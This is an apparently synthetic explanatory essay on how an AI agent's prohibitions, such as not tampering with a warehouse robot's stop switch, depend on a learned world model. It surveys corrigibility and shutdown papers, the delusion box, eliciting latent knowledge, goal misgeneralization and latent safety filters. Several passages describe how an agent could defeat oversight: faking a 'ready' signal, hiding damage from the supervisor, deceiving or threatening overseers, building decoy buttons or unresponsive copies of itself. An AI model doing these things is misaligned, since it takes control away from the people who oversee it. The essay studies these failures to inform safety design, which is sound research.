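# How an AI system's prohibitions refer to things in its learned world model, and whether they still refer after the model changes

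## How a prohibition comes to depend on a learned model

People who build AI agents usually want to rule out some acts whatever else the agent is doing. For example, a delivery robot should stay off the road, and no machine should disable its own off switch. A *prohibition* is a rule like this, stated in words. In older control software, engineers could write a prohibition directly in terms of quantities they had chosen and named, such as the angle of a joint. Many newer agents plan with a model of their surroundings that a neural network has learned from data, and nobody has named the quantities inside that model. A prohibition can then restrain the agent only if something in the learned model represents what the prohibition mentions.

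The *referent* of a word, or of a variable inside a machine, is the thing in the world that it stands for. The terms of a prohibition may have no referent in the first place, or may stop referring to the same thing after the model changes. This problem is separate from the agent's motives, because an agent that always follows its rule can still be protecting the wrong object.

### World models and planning by prediction

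A *world model* is the part of an agent that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts what its actions will do. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module of a control system learned to predict the next inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for modern neural networks and showed that an agent can train entirely inside simulations that its own model generates.

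An agent rarely observes everything that matters. A camera image, for example, doesn't show what is behind a shelf. The model therefore works with *latent variables*, or *latents*, which are quantities it infers from observations. In a neural network, the latent state is typically a long list of unlabeled numbers. The set of things, properties and states that a world model can represent is its *ontology*. A programmer can write a chess program's ontology of pieces and squares by hand. A learned model's ontology comes from training, and its contents depend on what the training rewards. Zidan and colleagues mention MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose model predicts only the quantities that its planning uses. Such a model can support superhuman play and still have no latents for things that don't affect the play.

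Planning by prediction means trying out actions inside the model before taking any. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how a robot does this with a video model from Meta. An operator supplies a picture of the goal, and the network turns the picture and the current camera frame into latents. The planner samples sequences of actions, the model predicts the latent each sequence would lead to, and the planner favours the sequences whose predicted latents are closest to the goal's. It then samples again around the best ones. The robot executes only the first action, and the cycle restarts from a new frame. *RoboJEPA* (2026) applies the same kind of search to a family of models trained on data from many types of robot, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The procedure doesn't involve anyone writing down object names such as "cup" or "table".

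### The chain from camera to constraint

Suppose a robot moves pallets in a warehouse. A red stop switch on the wall of one aisle cuts power to the robot's motors, and a supervisor decides when to use it. The robot's rule is "do not tamper with the switch or the supervisor's control of it".

Write $o$ for the robot's current observation, say a camera image, and $a$ for an action. Three functions carry the rule:

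$$z = E(o), \qquad z' = f(z, a), \qquad c(z) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The encoder $E$ turns the observation into a latent state $z$. The dynamics $f$ predict the next latent state $z'$ from the present one and an action. (*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) sets up its planner with the same two maps.) The *constraint* $c$ is the function that the agent actually computes in place of the prohibition. It returns 1 for a latent state that breaks the rule and 0 for any other. To check a plan $a_1, \dots, a_H$, the agent starts from $z_0 = E(o)$, computes $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_t)$ for each step, and rejects the plan if $c(z_t) = 1$ at any step. The verdict on the plan is therefore

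$$V(o, a_1, \dots, a_H) = \max_{1 \le t \le H} c(z_t).$$

Some robots work this way. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) represents failure as the set of latents that a learned classifier scores below zero; engineers can train this classifier together with the world model or afterwards. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built a complete system that turns camera images into motor commands. They trained the encoder and the dynamics on recorded images and actions, froze the encoder, and trained a small classifier on its latents. To make the classifier's training examples, they sampled configurations in a simulator, labelled each one with the simulator's own rule, and rendered it as an image. The planner treats a predicted state as safe only if its score is above a threshold. Nath and colleagues set that threshold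 using held-out images of violations, so that the classifier should accept a violation as safe only with a small, chosen probability.

This is good evidence that the chain can enforce a rule, though it may not extend to every kind of rule. Two of the rules in these experiments concerned the height of a cube and the angle of a robot arm's second joint. The simulator stores an exact number for each, so the labels are correct by construction. To label images for the warehouse rule, someone would first have to decide what makes a person the supervisor.

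The formula for $V$ depends on the state of the world only through the observation $o$, and everything after that is computed from latents. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) turn this into a short proof in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Let $x$ be the true state of the warehouse and $g$ the camera, so that $o = g(x)$. Suppose two different states $x$ and $x'$ produce the same latent, $E(g(x)) = E(g(x'))$. Any function of the latent and the action then gives the same output for both. Mootz and colleagues state the result for a single action, but it also holds for a plan of any length, since both rollouts start from the same $z_0$ and use the same $f$. If an action breaks the rule in one state and is harmless in the other, the constraint is wrong about one of them, and a better classifier on the same latent cannot fix this.

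Their proof also separates two ways the distinction can be lost. If the two camera images are identical, no encoder can distinguish the states, and the robot needs another sensor. If the images differ but $E$ has dropped the difference, a second encoder that reads the same image can recover it. The second case could occur in learned models. Mootz and colleagues cite results by Toso and others showing that an encoder trained to predict its own next latent can do perfectly well on that objective while keeping only features that are irrelevant to control.

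So the rule can fail at any one of these links while the other two work. The encoder may not register the small lamp that shows whether the switch has power. The dynamics may wrongly predict that the switch still works after a pallet has crushed its cable. Or the constraint may read the wrong part of an accurate latent state, such as the part that tracks red objects on walls. This last link, between a word in the prohibition and the part of the world model that the constraint reads, is the *binding*. Engineers can make it in several ways, such as using labelled examples, as above, or searching the model for a latent that already fits the word. Whichever method they choose, they need to know what kind of thing the word refers to.

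### A device, a role and a kind of act

"Switch", "supervisor" and "tamper" pick out quite different sorts of thing, and a camera image settles none of them.

A device is the robot's off-switch if pressing it stops the robot. Its colour, shape and position are only evidence of that function. Suppose an electrician reroutes the stop circuit to a new button at the loading dock and leaves the old red housing on the wall, disconnected. The aisle looks the same as before, but "the switch" now refers to the button at the dock. A constraint bound to the old housing would still keep the robot away from that housing, but would let it stack pallets in front of the new button.

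"Supervisor" names a role, which one person after another can fill. Suppose the company dismisses the supervisor on Friday and she comes back on Monday to empty her locker. She is the same person, but "supervisor" now refers to her successor. If the system identifies the supervisor by her face, the constraint now protects the control of someone who should have none. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Their concern is how well the person at the switch makes decisions, but the example also shows that being an overseer takes more than being within reach of the switch.

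Tampering is harder still, because it is a kind of act, defined by whether a change is authorised. On Tuesday the robot has a work order to unscrew the cover of the switch so that a technician can replace a contact. On Wednesday it unscrews the same cover with the same movements but has no work order, so only Wednesday's act is tampering. The cover ends up open on both days, so a constraint function $c(z)$ that reads one state at a time can separate them only if $z$ contains information about the permission or about what led up to the state. If the work order is stored in a database that none of the robot's sensors reach, the two situations may produce identical observations, in which case, by the argument of Mootz and colleagues, no encoder can help.

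The three words thus require the world model to represent different things. To track the switch, the model has to represent a causal connection, which somebody can test by pressing the button. To identify the supervisor, it has to represent the appointments and records that establish the role. To recognize tampering, it has to represent who has permitted what, and until when. The rule also protects a relation, the supervisor's *control* of the switch, which a robot can damage without going near the switch, for example by blocking the supervisor's office door with a pallet.

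### The shutdown button as a given variable

Formal work on off-switches mostly starts with the button already defined as a variable, so it doesn't address these difficulties. In *Corrigibility*, a founding paper on AI systems that accept correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) model an agent that takes an action, receives one observation from a finite set $O$, and takes a second action. The button is the subset of observations, $\mathrm{Press} \subset O$, that indicate the programmers have pressed it. The simplest version also takes as given a predicate $\mathrm{Sh}$ that is true of exactly those second actions that amount to shutting down. Soares and colleagues then ask how to combine an ordinary utility function with one that rewards shutdown, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing the press.

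*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses a model with states instead of observations. In one state, someone has pressed the button, so the agent shuts down at once. In the other, nobody has pressed it. The agent can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause, which differ in the probability it assigns to the pressed state. The primitives of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game are a human H, a robot R, and R's three options: to act at once and bypass H, to propose the action and wait, or to switch itself off. They prove that if H decides rationally, waiting is never worse for R than the other two options.

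That last result holds only if H, which the game takes as given, is someone who chooses based on what the action is worth to her. If she is replaced by a random process that lets the action through with probability $p$, waiting is worth $pU_a$, where $U_a$ is the value of the action. R can always get the larger of $U_a$ and 0 by acting or switching itself off, so waiting no longer has any advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast her with lightning. A lightning strike and a supervisor's hand may leave the robot in the same physical condition, with its power off, but the theorem covers only the hand. The game's notation specifies which of the two occurred, whereas a robot in a warehouse would have to infer it from $z$.

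These models are reasonable idealisations for studying incentives, and Soares and colleagues say plainly that they do not expect to attach such buttons to real agents. But the assumption leaves out the whole chain of $E$, $f$ and $c$. In the models, the variable "pressed" matches the fact by stipulation, so the agent cannot be mistaken about which button is the real one. In the warehouse, an agent could satisfy every condition of a proof while its indifference applied to a disconnected switch instead of the real button.

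The same papers acknowledge that some of the given terms would be hard to define. Soares and colleagues formalise a manipulative action as one that requires the agent to give something up and makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, but they warn that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subsystem correctable may also make a press less likely, because it reassures the programmers. They also think it is not obvious what counts as shutting down when an agent has half-built a building, since it could drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once or first take the building apart. Even within their formalism, once the agent can build successors, the final action alone no longer determines whether a shutdown has succeeded, so the utility function must also take the earlier action into account.

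Thornley similarly admits that he sees no simple formula covering all the forms of "button manipulation" he lists. Besides blocking the button, an agent could hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten the people in charge, enlist other agents, set up a decoy button, or create versions of itself that do not respond to the real one. He thinks training against these one by one might produce a set of separate aversions rather than a general one.

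*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) is more optimistic and argues that one advantage of shutdown as a goal is that it is easier to define than plausible alternatives. This may well be right, since "the robot's motors are off" is much clearer than "the customers are well served". But it is less reassuring about the warehouse rule, because shutdown happens to the agent itself, whereas the rule is about a device on a wall, a person's position and the permissions that separate repair from sabotage.

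### Rules over sensor readings

Designers can avoid having to find the stop switch among the model's unlabelled latents by writing the rule over raw sensor readings. Suppose the switch has a small transmitter that sends the robot a "ready" signal every second. The designers could then replace $c(z)$ with a function $r(o)$ of the readings, which rejects any plan that the model predicts will lose the signal.

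The attraction grows if the world model is going to change. An agent that replaces its ontology may find that its goal is no longer well defined in the new one, a situation called an ontological crisis. Readings escape this, as de Blanc observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), because the set of possible readings is a part of the ontology that stays the same. In his formal set-up the old and the new model may have different hidden states, but both must predict symbols from one fixed sensor alphabet. A rule over those symbols keeps its meaning whatever happens to the hidden states. (The alphabet is fixed by assumption. De Blanc leaves the replacement of a sensor to later work, and a new transmitter with a new signal format would break $r(o)$ too.)

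He still finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those effects. This objection applies directly to prohibitions. In the warehouse, $r(o)$ protects the "ready" signal. If a pallet crushes the cable between the switch and the motors while the transmitter runs on its own battery, the signal continues but the switch can no longer stop the motors. This can happen without any cheating, because the reading is the same whether or not the switch works. A plan that lets the transmitter's battery run flat also breaks the rule, even though the switch still works.

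A planner that searches many plans can also find some that deliberately preserve the reading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses the delusion box, a construction by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that isolates this possibility. As part of its action, the agent may choose a function $d$ that rewrites what the environment sends, so that it receives $d(o)$ instead of $o$. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose reward arrives as an observation will use the box, because exploration can make it nearly certain that the box exists, and using the box gives it the maximum reward at every step, which is more than it averages otherwise. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. The problem for a prohibition doesn't depend on them, because a plan that includes faking the "ready" signal passes $r(o)$, so the rule allows it. The button of Soares and colleagues is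 also a set of observations, and it avoids the problem only because they stipulate in their model that the observation is accurate.

Hibbard's remedy is to infer a model of the environment from the history of actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he evaluates that belief. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not his estimate of the dogs. A constraint $c(z)$ over the modelled world has the same advantage over $r(o)$. If the model represents the crushed cable, the constraint can register a violation even while the "ready" signal continues. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not claim a general proof.

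A rule defined over the agent's model depends on learned structure, which the sensor rule did not. Hibbard says that for a game like chess, the designer can program the model and the utility function together, while for a wholly unknown environment there is nothing to define a model-based utility function over. The physical world falls between these cases. Designers know roughly what it contains, so they can write specifications, such as a description or some pictures, for the agent to match against its learned model. If nothing matches, Hibbard's agent fails or keeps searching. In the warehouse, a specification can also match the wrong object, because a photograph of the red switch fits the disconnected housing as well as it fitted the working one.

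## Ways of attaching a prohibition to a learned model

To make the robot's constraint protect the stop switch, an engineer has to tie the word "switch" to something the model computes. She can write a formula, label pictures, describe how a switch is built, point to the cause of a signal, or use the plain word and rely on a language model to interpret it. Two events in the warehouse would test any of these methods fairly. If an electrician reroutes the stop circuit to the loading dock, the constraint should protect it there. If a pallet crushes the cable out of sight, the constraint should count as violated even though the switch looks the same.

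### A test written by hand

Suppose the engineers build the world model themselves and include a variable $w$, which is 1 when pressing the switch would cut power to the motors and 0 otherwise. They can then write the constraint as $c(z) = 1 - w$. The constraint depends on $w$ however the model is trained. Training affects only whether the model predicts $w$ correctly, for example that a crushed cable sets it to 0.

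The drawback of this method is that the model has to keep the form the engineers gave it. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example in which programmers want an AI to make diamonds. They give it a model in which every atom is a token with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so the test for diamond looks for a type-6 token whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. This works if every world the AI can consider consists of such tokens, but ours doesn't, because atoms have parts. According to the article, an AI that could consider only such worlds would explain the results of quantum physics by supposing that a giant computer made of these simple atoms was simulating them.

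A warehouse robot's model that can represent only one wired switch would have a smaller version of this problem when the company adds wireless stop buttons. The robot's motors would sometimes stop with nobody near the switch, and the model could only represent this as a fault. Most learned models have no variable like $w$, so engineers usually have to infer the constraint from examples.

### Labelled examples and a user's picture

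Nath and colleagues' robots learned to recognise violations from labelled images, which is the usual way to attach a prohibition to a learned model. The labels determine which training images count as violations, and the training procedure determines how the prohibition applies to everything else. The prohibition is fixed before the robot starts work.

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the rule afterwards, by showing the robot a picture of what it should avoid. The encoder turns the picture into a latent $z_c$. A second small network $P$, the projector, maps both $z_c$ and the robot's current latent $z$ into a space where closeness is supposed to mean "similar in the way that matters for safety". The constraint is then

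$$c(z; z_c) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \mathrm{sim}(P(z), P(z_c)) \ge \theta,$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers.

To set the threshold $\theta$, Agrawal and colleagues used held-out pairs of images that count as similar by the user's standard. They ordered the pairs from most to least similar according to the network and chose a cut-off that a new similar pair would meet with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 199 pairs and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the cut-off is the similarity of the 180th pair. They then trained a filter inside the world model to override any action that would lead to an unavoidable violation. During this training, they used random images from the model's data in place of the user's picture, so a new picture requires no retraining.

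In a simulation of a small car, the filter adapted to 50 different pictures. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 0.942. A comparison filter that used the car's true coordinates, in effect a hand-written test, reached 0.964. When Agrawal and colleagues removed the projector and compared the raw latents, balanced accuracy fell to 0.755. They also used a real robot arm to replay 30 recorded motions that swept sweets across a table towards forbidden spots. With the filter on, the sweets came too close less than 2% of the time.

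The fall to 0.755 suggests that closeness in a model's latent space is a poor guide to what a person means by a picture. A photograph shows a place, colours, objects and their arrangement, and any of these could be the thing to avoid. In these experiments, the engineers chose position through the projector's training labels, which counted two images as similar if the car was in nearly the same position in both or, for the arm, if the sweets were. So when a user shows a picture of sweets in the left corner, the robot keeps sweets out of that corner.

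Suppose the supervisor photographs a pallet jammed against the red switch. If the projector was trained on position, the robot will keep pallets away from that part of the wall, even after the electrician has moved the circuit to the dock. A cable crushed behind a rack doesn't resemble the photograph, so the prohibition won't cover it. To make similarity track function instead, someone would have to label pairs of images by whether a press stops the motors, which requires testing the switch. Agrawal and colleagues also state some limits of their method. It covers only pictures of the kind the world model saw in training, and the projector needs a lot of labels. The statistical guarantee applies to the similarity score, not to the learned filter that acts on it.

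### Two rules that fit the same labels

Having the supervisor look at the switch and say whether it is intact takes much less effort. But her labels fit at least two rules: "switch intact", meaning that a press would stop the motors, and "switch looks intact to the supervisor".

| Case | What has happened | Switch intact | Looks intact to the supervisor | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Intact |
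| Training 2 | Dust has settled on the housing | Yes | Yes | Intact |
| Training 3 | A forklift has torn off the button | No | No | Broken |
| Training 4 | A pallet has crushed the cable in plain view | No | No | Broken |
| Later | A pallet has crushed the cable behind a rack | No | Yes | Not given |

Both rules match all four training labels, so a procedure that only counts errors can't distinguish them. In the later case, a constraint that computes the first rule reports a violation and a constraint that computes the second doesn't. Now suppose the supervisor mistakenly labels a fifth training switch intact when it has a loose contact inside. "Looks intact" then matches all five labels and "intact" matches only four, so training favours the wrong rule.

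*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) states this problem in a general form. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by choosing complicated sequences of actions. A predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed sequence, works out what would happen, and outputs the video that the camera would record. Some sequences leave the diamond in place, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera but produce the same video. So the designers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?". They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and a constraint learned from labels is a reporter of this kind that answers only one question.

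Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, for example, the translator finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. With $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $o$ for what the camera has shown so far, $a$ for the actions and $v(z)$ for the predicted video, the two answers are

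$$\text{translator: } t(z), \qquad \text{simulator: } h(o, a, v(z)).$$

The two reporters agree whenever the person would be right, so if people label only the cases they can judge correctly, both reporters have exactly the same error in training.

Here the latent contains the relevant fact and some function of it is correct, but the labels don't determine which one. Mootz and colleagues proved a different difficulty, in which the latent has lost the fact, so no function of it can be correct.

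The argument shows that training can produce the simulator, but not how often it does. Christiano and colleagues assume that both the person and the predictor reason with tidy networks of causes and effects, arguing that a good training method should at least work in a simple case. They find it plausible that a reporter would generalise honestly, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. More cameras would also help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding sensors faster than a capable system finds ways around them.

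### Evidence from video games

Experiments with game-playing agents show that training sometimes settles on the unintended rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened much less often when they put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels.

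The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned points only for the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the experiment to argue that an AI can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one perfectly.

A second experiment is closer to the red switch example. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. During training, it had never had to choose between colour and shape.

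These agents reacted directly to the screen and didn't plan with a world model, so the comparison with constraints is loose. Their nearest equivalent to a constraint is the *critic*, a part of the network that scores how promising a situation is. Langosco and colleagues checked it on 950 CoinRun images and found that the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the score, while being near the end of the level raised it a lot. When they then made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest scores just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. A robot's behaviour may likewise be poor evidence of what its learned constraint responds to.

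Later work has studied how many training examples must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that should find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner is wrong, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training that stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score can produce such a mouse. In their experiments with ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until distinguishing examples made up about 10% of the data in two environments and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun is not a general rule.

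Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a remedy. Instead of drawing training mazes at random, they used a second program to favour mazes where the agent's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best achievable score, is largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly when the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those mazes. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum does nearly as well as possible on every mixture of mazes. Actual training methods only approximate this. In most tests, these methods produced more robust agents than random sampling did, but in an environment with keys and chests, one method did worse because it estimated regret badly.

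For the switch, the remedy would mean training on many hidden faults. That seems worth doing when a simulator or a physical test supplies the labels. It fails if the labels are the supervisor's impressions, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare cases. A constraint that computes "looks intact" would agree with every impression she has, so its measured regret would be zero and the search for hard cases would find none.

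*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that if a planner's reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions can make things worse, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, a robot that accurately predicts what its supervisor can see can find more plans that damage the cable out of her sight, and a "looks intact" constraint will allow them all.

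How bad a failure has to be before it counts also matters more for prohibitions than for games. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as goal-directed behaviour with low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they don't formally define "low". A robot that disables its switch once in a thousand shifts would have an excellent average score even though it had broken a prohibition.

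### A description to search for

A description of how the switch works avoids the supervisor's impressions altogether. This is Hibbard's proposal for goals, and he shows how it works in a very small world. The world has three true-or-false variables that change at every step:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1},$$

where "xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, and where $s$ comes out the opposite way 1% of the time. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. Its designer doesn't know what model it will learn, so he defines its utility in words: 1 if a chosen action equals the variable that the agent can't observe, and 0 otherwise.

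What the agent sees mostly repeats in a cycle of seven steps. Keeping track of its place in that cycle takes three true-or-false variables, which have eight joint values, because two have only four. The agent therefore has to add a third variable to its model, and the designer's description matches that one. Hibbard also proves that the agent, if it has learned the right model, won't overwrite its own observations even though it could, because doing so would make its estimate of $r$ worse. The proof relies on the 1% of surprises, since an agent with an accurate model of a perfectly predictable world would have no reason to keep observing it.

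Hibbard adds that a description may match several things at once. Arbital's more realistic example describes a carbon atom as six of one kind of part near six each of two other kinds, and diamond as carbon atoms that each share parts with four similar neighbours. A program could search for this pattern without knowing in advance how the model represents diamond, and could repeat the search after the model changes. But the program must be able to read the model's structure, so Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models made of variables and explicit causal links. The unlabelled latents of a typical neural network don't have this structure.

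If the warehouse robot did have such a model, the engineers could describe the switch as "a part that a person can press, such that pressing it cuts power to the motors whatever the planner outputs". This description fits the new button at the dock but not the dead red housing, so the binding passes the first test, which a photograph failed. However, a plan that breaks the switch by crushing its cable also stops the switch from fitting the description. If the program searches each predicted state afresh, it will find no switch in the later states and therefore won't detect the damage. The program has to find the switch in the present state and follow that same part through the plan, or treat a missing match as a violation.

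The description is also too broad, because the main circuit breaker and the plug on the robot's battery fit it. Arbital recommends that the AI ask its programmers about such ambiguities, especially when different answers would call for different actions. It also notes that asking leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the AI then needs a correct binding for "programmers". The warehouse robot would need one for "supervisor".

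### Pointing to a cause

Designers who can't describe the thing they mean may still be able to point to its effects. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives the example of a teacher who shows an AI some strawberries through a webcam. She wants to convey that a nearby cause of these pixels is a strawberry. An AI that instead learned to recognise the pixels might meet its goal by holding a picture in front of the webcam. The designers therefore supply signals and an instruction to look for the concept among the signals' causes. This rules out mere images of the intended object, but every signal has a long chain of causes, and the instruction doesn't specify which one is meant.

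In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky argues that a capable learner will tend to select the wrong concept. In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal and another presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The causal chain runs from the strawberry through her eyes and her judgement to the button. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "whatever makes the button go down" explains that label better than "strawberry" does, because concepts later in the chain include the effects of everything earlier, as well as the mistakes. So the better the learner understands the people who label its data, the more strongly the data favour a concept that is partly about those people.

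Experiments don't help the AI correct this, because a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the labeller also gets a positive answer. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He suggests limiting how complicated the strawberry concept can become, or keeping everything the AI learns about the labeller in a separate part of the model. He worries that a sufficiently capable system might still encode a model of the labeller in some very complicated property of the strawberry.

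For the warehouse, "whatever causes the ready signal" is a poor pointer because it refers to the battery-powered transmitter, not the cable. A weekly test would make a better one. Someone presses the button, the motors stop, and the constraint protects whatever carried the effect from the button to the motors, including the cable. If the circuit and its tests move to the dock, the binding moves too. The engineers would still have to specify that they mean the wiring and not the finger on the button, and they would have to keep the robot from learning to protect "whatever makes the technician record a pass" instead.

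### An ordinary word

The remaining option is to give the robot the sentence "do not tamper with the switch" and use a language model, a network trained to predict text, to interpret it. The designers supply almost nothing beyond the sentence, so what it refers to depends on what the network has learned about how people use "switch" and on a learned connection between words and the robot's view of the warehouse.

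A reader commenting on Arbital's article on diamonds argues that any serious approach will look more like language learning, in which a system has to work out from its perceptions how words correspond to a world it doesn't yet know. The commenter expects that whatever taught the system the word "programmer" could find the programmers again under a new theory of physics, and suspects that much of the difficulty comes from the diamond example, which leads people to try writing definitions by hand.

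The objection has force against hand-written tests, and it fits the rerouted circuit quite well. A robot that can read the electrician's work order could infer, without new labels, that "the switch" now means the button at the dock. But for the cable behind the rack, learning from text brings back the human simulator. People write "the switch is fine" when it looks fine to them. Training a network to predict what they write tends to favor representing what they would think, and the network may or may not use the facts they have missed. General usage also can't determine which of the building's many switches the rule refers to, or whether unscrewing a cover counts as tampering when the work order has expired. Those answers depend on the site and the people who run it.

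### When people's concepts match nothing

Whichever method engineers choose, they are trying to match a concept in someone's head. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is hard even before any question of learning or labels. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. They don't care about their raw sensations, or directly about atoms. They also want these things to actually be as they hope, not just to look that way. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to those latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

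A concept in one model of the world sometimes has a clear counterpart in another. Trees are a pattern that repeats in many places, so examining one tells you something about the others, and Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would notice this. But when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts, there is no counterpart to find. An AI that wants to help her can adopt her model, but it will then predict badly because her model is wrong. If it keeps its own more accurate model, the thing she cares about may have no definition in it. Improving the AI's model doesn't remove this dilemma, because AI designers don't get to choose the model in people's heads.

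A warehouse rule can also refer to something that doesn't exist. Suppose the rule book forbids disturbing "the interlock", a device that the supervisor believes will hold the motors off whenever the switch cover is open. The installers left it out to save money and didn't tell her. An accurate model of the warehouse would therefore have no latent for the interlock. The supervisor could still label pictures to show where she thinks it is, and would probably mark the empty grey box under the switch. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to recognize the box, so the rule would protect the box.

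## Prohibitions about things the model does not represent

An accurate model had no latent for the interlock because the interlock didn't exist. A prohibition can also have nothing in the model to bind to when the thing it concerns is real. Suppose the contacts inside the stop switch can overheat and weld together, so that pressing the button no longer cuts the power. The rule should then forbid any plan that overheats them. But the robot has only a colour camera, and a hot contact behind a plastic cover looks just like a cold one, so no encoder trained on its images can represent the temperature.

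Roboticists have run experiments on situations like this one. Most of the experiments use a latent safety filter, which applies a learned constraint to a robot's future states as well as its current one.

### How a latent safety filter works

A *latent safety filter* checks each action that a robot's ordinary controller proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Its first part is a classifier $\ell$ that scores a latent state $z$ below zero if the state breaks the rule, so $c(z) = 1$ when $\ell(z) < 0$. Engineers usually fix the classifier in advance, although Agrawal and colleagues let the user set it with a picture.

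The classifier alone reacts too late. A fast-moving robot may still be a metre from the switch, with a good score, when it can no longer brake in time. The filter therefore also has a *value function*:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z,a))\}.$$

The value $V(z)$ is the lowest score the robot will get from now on if it always takes the safest action. If the robot scores $+1$ now but every available course ends in a collision that scores $-1$, then $V(z) = -1$. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which introduces a filter that adapts when the model's predictions turn out wrong, explains that a negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does.

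The remaining part is a *fallback policy*, which picks the action with the highest value. At each step, the filter computes the value $Q(z,a)$ of taking the proposed action $a$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards. If $Q(z,a)$ is above a small threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback.

The latent state in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* has 544 numbers, too many to compute $V$ exactly. Engineers instead train networks by trial and error inside the world model to approximate $V$ and the fallback, so errors in the model's predictions can make both wrong. For example, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model that, in a situation unlike its training data, predicted that the robot would jump instantly from the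 failure region to a safe place.

The classifier usually learns from images that people have labelled by looking at them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind this, that the observation alone shows whether the rule has been broken. The assumption is reasonable for the paper's example, a robot that must not spill the contents of a bag, but it doesn't hold for a hot contact behind a cover.

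### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested filters on rules for which the assumption fails. They point out that if an engineer has listed temperature as a variable, the robot can estimate it and track the uncertainty of that estimate, even without a thermometer. A learned model that has never received evidence of temperature may have no such variable, in which case it can't represent uncertainty about temperature either.

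They distinguish two ways a model can fall short. In an *estimation gap*, the observations aren't enough to determine whether the robot is breaking the rule now. In a *prediction gap*, the observations show a violation once it has happened, but earlier observations aren't enough to predict it reliably.

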